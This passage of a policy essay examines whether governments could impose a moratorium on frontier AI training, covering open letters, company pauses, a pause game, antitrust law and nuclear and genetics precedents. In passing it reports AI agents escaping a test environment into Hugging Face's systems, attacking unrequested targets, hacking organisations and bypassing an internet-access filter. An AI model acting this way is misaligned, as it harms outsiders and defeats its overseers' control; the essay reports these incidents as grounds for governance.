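# Can governments bring about a moratorium on frontier AI training?

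## From a six-month pause letter to calls for government action

A moratorium on frontier AI training would be a government order that stops companies from building AI models more capable than the ones they already have, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. No government has issued one. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when a think tank asked AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months and wanted governments to step in if the companies would not. The companies did not pause. By late 2026, some of the most prominent calls for a slowdown were coming from the companies' own chief scientists and executives, who were appealing to the US government.

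A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is far from one now. A model's parameters are an enormous set of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. For a typical language model, the developer starts with more or less random values, has the model predict the next piece of a text, and adjusts the parameters after each error so that later predictions are slightly better. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Training also includes further rounds on the finished base model, such as rewarding it when it completes a task correctly. The developer may then use the model inside the company, including for research on its successor, before any customer has access to it. This is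 usually called internal deployment.

Public debate tends to confuse four measures. A voluntary pause is a halt that developers choose and can end when they like. A moratorium, as used here, is a halt that a government imposes and enforces. Pacing means slowing development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up, and either companies or governments could do it. An approval regime bars a company from releasing a product or beginning an activity until an authority has cleared it.

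An approval regime only delays companies if the authority clears every application. Its effect also depends on when approval is required. A company that needs approval only before release can keep training and using the unreleased model internally. If approval is required before a training run, the company cannot start without it, and a regulator who keeps refusing has created something close to a moratorium.

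### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) started the debate. It is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter's signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

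The original text therefore distinguished the voluntary pause from the moratorium, which was the fallback. Press coverage immediately blurred this distinction. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories were calling for a "six-month moratorium", which makes the fallback sound like the main request.

The request was also narrower than its reputation, since it did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted policymakers to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, and establish liability for harm caused by AI, among other measures. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published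 on 31 March, the institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months, so the pause could at best have started the work.

Critics immediately asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute answered that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The institute did not give a figure. The letter also did not include a method of verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping to a rule or agreement, and it referred to "governments" without specifying a government or law.

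Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter launched, and the institute had 27,565 by 5 May 2023. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and three researchers at the Google laboratory DeepMind. Pranksters had also added some fake names before the institute was ready to publish. The institute's list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the people who could have stopped a frontier training run.

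No major developer paused in the six months after the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. This was close to what the letter requested of OpenAI, but it reflected the company's own schedule. Altman did not commit to any length of time, and outsiders could not verify his statement. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute noted that companies were spending vast sums on infrastructure for even larger training runs. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

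Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought the letter's six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of existing AI systems, and others thought the letter drew attention away from those harms towards science fiction. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. His objection has held up best, because a voluntary pause lets everyone who doesn't join it carry on training. The later appeals all include some attempt to deal with this problem.

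### From companies to governments

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a shorter and more drastic text. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in nearly every domain. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio signed again, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the businessman Richard Branson. The AI Safety Newsletter, which reported more than 50,000 signatories, called it a campaign for a "superintelligence moratorium". That description is fair because the prohibition has conditions for ending.

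The new demand differed from the 2023 one in two ways. It called for a prohibition, which made sense only as a demand on states, because a company can pause its own work but cannot prohibit its rivals from doing anything. It also applied to the development of superintelligence, which did not yet exist, rather than to training above the level of an existing model. That is harder to write into a rule, because an official would have to judge in advance which training run might produce a superintelligence. From the start, opponents raised this difficulty of drawing and enforcing the line.

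The mood shifted again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's models had also hacked real organisations. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited both companies' incidents when he called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

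The petition that Gottheimer backed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had appeared on 28 July. Its signatories were employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of them in an early count and more than 1,300 a week after its launch. The petition says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement), AI could advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". The petition argues that competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

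This is a request for a way to slow AI development, and it leaves open whether anyone should use it. Nolan noted that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". Much of the public heard a different message. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, described the staff as urging Washington to slow development so that safety measures could catch up.

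The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but early signatures came from only a small share of lab employees. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared those signatures with LinkedIn's staff figures. He found that 9.8 per cent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

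The signatories disagreed about how a means of slowing AI development should be used. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposed any stop. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted the company to start with more transparency about its own training and internal deployment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the 2023 letter, thought the new text understated the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. thezvi shared some of the complaint but thought the ambiguity was necessary to get so many signatures. He is probably right, but as a result the statement shows wide support for preparing to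 slow down and gives little indication of how many signatories would accept a halt to their own training runs.

By September, people inside the companies were speaking more sharply. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published, the lead sponsors of three state laws called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all".

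### Amodei's three steps

Later that month, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

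He had thought little of the 2023 proposal because nobody could tell him what developers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones might behave. He thinks current models are worth studying closely, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better answer than the 2023 letter had. It also implies that a pause is worth more the later it happens, until some unknown point when it comes too late.

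His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
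2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can take only the first step on its own. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination under the second step are legally challenging and will need government support. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had already argued that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, was discouraging labs from collaborating on safety. The third step is up to governments from the start. Yet in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

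None of this amounts to a moratorium. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also endorsed the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, which would delay release but not training.

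In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that helps set limits on the pace of development has an interest in what those limits are. In November, Amodei moved towards legislation with a set of proposed principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

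In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with the Trump administration's export controls, as Nolan reported. This is only a partial precedent for a moratorium on training, because the suspension stopped access to finished models. It remains an open question which government could stop training, under which legal power, and for how long.

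## Why developers struggle to hold a pause, and what a government adds

A government would not need to order a pause if the companies could hold one themselves. Several of their leaders say they want a slower pace, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work. But each company decided alone what to stop and when to start again, and neither persuaded all its rivals to stop with it. A simple game with made-up numbers helps explain why.

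### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each choose between pausing and racing, and neither can bind the other. The points below measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting money, safety and anything else it cares about.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

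If developer B pauses, developer A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is one point better either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A sincere promise from A to pause doesn't solve it, because B does better by racing even if it believes the promise.

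Suppose an authority fines any developer it catches racing. If it detects a violation with probability p and the fine is F, measured in the same points, the expected fine for racing is pF. When the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice if 3 is more than 4 − pF. When the rival races, pausing is better if 0 is more than 1 − pF. Both conditions reduce to pF > 1, so an authority that detects half of all violations needs a fine above 2, and one that detects a tenth of them needs a fine above 10. The fine must also increase with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 10 points instead of 4, pF would have to exceed 7 to make pausing the better choice when the rival pauses.

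The result depends heavily on what a developer gains by racing alone. Suppose this is worth only 2, perhaps because customers avoid a company that has cut corners. If B pauses, A now gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. If B races, A still does better to race. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pausing is better when q is above one half. The two developers then need only enough trust in each other, which they might create without any fines by showing each other what they are doing. A small penalty would still help. With pF at 0.5, A would pause if it thought the chance of B pausing was above one in four.

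Real developers make this choice repeatedly, which makes a pause easier to hold. Even with the original numbers, two developers who can see each other's moves could sustain a pause if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks it. The threat works if each round matters to them at least a third as much as the one before. It fails if a single round can settle the race, because a developer who expects recursive self-improvement to give the winner a permanent lead has little to fear from later retaliation.

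### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game, the old pledge had committed Anthropic to pause even against a racing rival, an outcome worth 0.

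OpenAI's first pause of the year followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on models meant for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. The law firm Holland & Knight adds in *AI Pacing Agreements* that OpenAI slowed its broader development and paused work on Astra, its next flagship model. Rivals kept releasing products. Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac.

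Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, after its models breached real organisations during tests. It said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Other training could continue.

OpenAI paused a second time in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter meant to restrict its internet access. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause lasted. In the same week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

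The next delay was not prompted by an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, or parameters. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, and does not mention any rival that matched the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment.

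Outsiders have little means of checking any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day that pretraining began. It accepted that the company had moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on their later training anyway. Nothing public rules this out, and a delay to pretraining does not stop work on models that already exist.

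Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety research. The wait at least restricts internal deployment. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, it gave up revenue and perhaps part of its lead, but could still use the model in-house.

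In the simplest form of the game, nobody pauses alone, so these episodes are evidence against it. The most likely explanation is that the payoffs changed. OpenAI's agents were attacking outsiders, and carrying on had become dangerous for the company itself. Anthropic could accept a six-week delay because it was near the front of the race, though Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers can apparently pause alone when carrying on looks worse, or when they would lose only weeks. A few weeks is far short of the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei had in mind.

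Developers can resist a longer pause out of concern for safety as well as greed. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, imagined a developer who thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well under its own control and a 60 per cent chance under a rival's. If the rival will carry on, stopping alone makes the world less safe by the developer's own estimate. This is a serious argument for racing, but every developer can believe at the same time that it is the safer one.

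It is unclear which version of the game the companies are playing. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which sounds like the game in which only trust is missing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models, as Clubic reported in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. If he is right, a developer gains less from racing alone than it seems to. But Hugging Face was not the customer OpenAI was testing its models for, and harm to outsiders reduces a developer's sales only indirectly. Companies also have a reason to describe the problem as one of trust even if they would cheat, so it would be unwise to rely on information alone.

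### Pausing when a dangerous capability appears

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had worked out a plan for a joint pause three years earlier. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), tied the halt to what tests find, whereas the open letter of that year would have stopped everyone on a fixed date. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
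2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, while the others remain paused.
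5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, several companies might have paused at once after the Hugging Face attack if they had agreed beforehand to treat such behaviour as a failed test. Instead, OpenAI paused and the others made their own decisions.

The weak point is the wording of the trigger. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a result must be and did not define which models count as "similar". A high threshold could miss a dangerous model, while a low one would stop the industry too often. Each paused developer would have a reason to argue that its model was different. A developer that knows a bad result will halt its work also has a reason to test less thoroughly, so somebody must make sure it runs the tests.

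Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes a developer comply. The first relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause. An auditor raises the chance of detection, p, and gives each company more reason to trust the others. The fine, F, is harder to impose without a government. Developers could accept contractual liability for breaking their commitments, but a contract between rivals to stop work could violate competition law.

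### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to cut output as illegal in itself, without weighing its benefits. They judge other collaborations under the "rule of reason", which compares the good they do for competition with the harm. As Holland & Knight explain, a pacing agreement could be judged under either approach. A promise to slow capability development together looks like an output restriction. Joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, looks much safer legally but does not guarantee that anybody slows down.

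Lawyers disagree about how great the antitrust risk is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the labs had limited their options by describing the slowdown as the goal. He said they could have stressed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk are lawful and increase output. A contributor to Lawfare judged that a coordinated pause might be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take, but was also the kind of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

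In September, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Within days, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, speaking for himself, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). He feared they were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected on similar grounds. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Washington Monthly).

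Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He was considering whether to update guidance on sharing cybersecurity information and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. On 17 September he said no lab had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

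New guidance would solve only part of the problem. The existing statement dates from 2014 and covers technical details of threats, such as how to recognise an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that discussions of training investment, release dates or the pace of development carry more legal risk. Yet a developer needs this kind of information to tell whether a rival has really paused. Guidance also governs only how the agencies enforce the law. It can't stop private parties from suing or create a new exemption, which would take an act of Congress.

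Four paying users of AI chatbots had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a proposed class action filed on 18 September. Their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down rested largely on Amodei's essay and the approving public replies that the other companies' leaders gave the same day. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own. Public statements of support seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed pact with dates and penalties would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

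Under US law, a developer can pause alone, which scores 0 in the game if its rival races, but it is risky to sign the agreement that would give each developer 3. Altman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the companies don't need an exemption to begin working together on safety. They are probably right about sharing warnings and test methods, but that doesn't mean the companies could safely agree to stop training.

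European law raises the same difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts anticompetitive agreements, and Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they do not keep new competitors out. As a warning, Clubic cites a case in which the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had collaborated on emission controls and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The cases differ because the carmakers held back a public benefit and AI developers would be holding back a risk, but the carmakers were fined even though their collaboration began with good intentions.

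The Commission's leaders gave mixed signals in September, and nothing they said amounts to an exemption from competition law. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technology, thought an agreement to slow down was unrealistic because somebody would always want to accelerate (Diario de Ibiza, *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global*, 2026). A day later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU would bring the labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). The EU's antitrust chief then said that competition in AI reduces the risk (Perlman, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, 2026).

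### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and market forces then push its rivals to copy it. In his November essay, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Publishing safety techniques and risk analyses has a similar effect, because other companies can adopt the techniques and the public can question those that don't.

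OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators faster than any legislature could have acted. Voluntary steps also give lawmakers something to copy. A company that has tried a 14-day wait can report what it cost and where the definitions failed, so officials don't have to guess. The pauses of 2026 also showed that a leading company can stop part of its training without collapsing.

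But companies most readily adopt practices that require little sacrifice, and a long halt to training would require a great deal. Amodei admits to a further tension, since the method works best for the leading company but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi replied that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade if Anthropic's best practice is still inadequate. He also reported that the labs were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

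Karpf's objection is about who should decide. He pointed out that the bank supervisors in Amodei's precedent are there because the government requires it, and he doubted that evaluators would stay independent without that backing. If Anthropic's funders paid them well, they would depend on the industry they were checking, and if they earned a fifth of what the staff working beside them earned, they would eventually apply to join them. He also expected Anthropic to revise its proposals when they got in its way. The company had withdrawn its pause pledge seven months earlier, which supports that expectation whether or not its reasons were good.

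Amodei agrees with some of this, writing in a passage quoted by thezvi that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The race to the top is a good way to find out which safety measures work and to make them normal, but it has not so far led several companies to hold a pause together.

### What only a state can supply

A state can make one rule for every developer in its territory, including those that would never join a voluntary scheme. Zuckerberg did not endorse the September call to slow down, and a pact without Meta would leave out a well-funded rival that could carry on. A common rule also avoids much of the antitrust problem, because companies that each obey the law have not made a deal with one another. Even the subscribers who brought the antitrust suit do not object to the four companies they sued asking Congress or the White House for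 regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

A state can also require a developer to hand over training schedules and internal test results, question its staff under oath, and punish it for lying. A regulator can check each company's records confidentially, so rivals could learn that everyone was complying without learning each other's plans. In the game, these powers raise both the chance of catching a cheat and each developer's confidence that the other is pausing. An outside evaluator invited by a company can do some of this checking, but only for as long as the company allows it.

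Developers also cannot easily create penalties for themselves. The size of a penalty matters because the potential gains are enormous. Clubic put the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic at a trillion dollars or more as they prepared to sell shares to the public, and a company of that size could treat a fine of a few million as a cost of doing business. A state can raise the fine, suspend the activity or prosecute the people responsible.

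Government action also has weaknesses. Ferguson's worry about protecting established companies applies as much to a badly designed law as to an exemption, and a domestic rule does not bind developers in rival states. Heavy fines achieve little without inspectors. If a regulator had a 1 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden training run, the fine in the original game would have to exceed 100 points to deter it, twenty-five times what a developer gains by racing alone.

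## What earlier moratoria on research and weapons tests show

Scientists and governments have halted dangerous work before. Three nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, geneticists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, and the US government froze funding for certain virus research in 2014. Since 2015, scientists have also tried to prevent the birth of gene-edited children, with less success. People arguing about an AI pause often cite these cases, sometimes inaccurately. The science historian Luis Campos told Michigan Public (2025) that the best-known case, a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, has become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke for all kinds of purposes.

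### Geneticists pause their own experiments

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg of Stanford had already put off one such experiment after a colleague objected.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research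 agency, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance with the pause on recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* nevertheless describes the pause as "universally observed". *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, quotes the same phrase from a later article by Berg, who had called the pause, so the evidence for perfect compliance comes partly from him.

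The NIH set up its committee in October 1974, four months before the Asilomar conference. At Asilomar, about 150 scientists considered whether to end the original pause, which had lasted seven months. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most work should go ahead behind safety barriers that matched the estimated risk. These ranged from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and compulsory showers. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

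In June 1976, the NIH turned the Asilomar conference's recommendations into detailed, stricter guidelines for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The agency funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), other federal agencies adopted the rules and most companies chose to follow them. Members of Congress proposed tougher laws, including a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, but neither chamber voted on any of the bills. The National Library of Medicine claims that state and local proposals also failed, but Johnson, who was writing much closer to the events, reports that several states and local governments did regulate the research.

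The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, as scientists came to think they had overestimated the danger. By July 1981 it had exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used.

Commercial interests caused more problems after the pause than during it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the July letter calling for the pause. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Early the next year, a researcher racing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory kept working with the results after it discovered the breach, and the university investigated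 only when rumours spread. The NIH guidelines covered natural DNA, so Genentech legally avoided them by building its insulin gene from chemicals.

The scientists' voluntary pause held for seven months, when nobody had a product to sell, while a laboratory broke the NIH's rules about seven months after they took effect. This doesn't show that voluntary restraint works better, because the scientists had agreed to a short delay in a few experiments, whereas the NIH had to police a whole field for years as its commercial value grew.

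### Three governments stop testing nuclear weapons

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public alarm about radioactive fallout grew, and at the end of March 1958 the Soviets announced that they would stop testing unilaterally. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three hurried through some last tests that autumn. The moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

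The day after scientists from both sides finished a report on how to detect cheating, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests. The scientists had concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But diplomats could not agree on who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site, and the moratorium began and ended without an inspection system.

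Inspection mattered because an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, but the Soviets saw them as spies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, would accept an imperfect system that still discouraged cheating, but conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one. The two sides were getting closer to an agreement in the spring of 1960, until the Soviets shot down an American spy plane over their territory.

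Khrushchev resumed Soviet nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy followed with underground tests two weeks later. Armed forces on both sides had been pressing their leaders to resume, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. A pause in AI training could end in a similar rush if developers kept adding chips while they waited, a build-up that researchers call a compute overhang.

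The negotiators tried again for a complete ban. American officials had at first wanted 20 inspections a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept only two or three. In the end, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. France and China ignored the treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

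Burr and Montford consider the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty a major success for public health because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers. But they also point out that it made underground testing routine, which helped the arms race continue. Similarly, a ban on releasing new AI models would let development continue if companies could still train them.

### A funder stops paying for virus research

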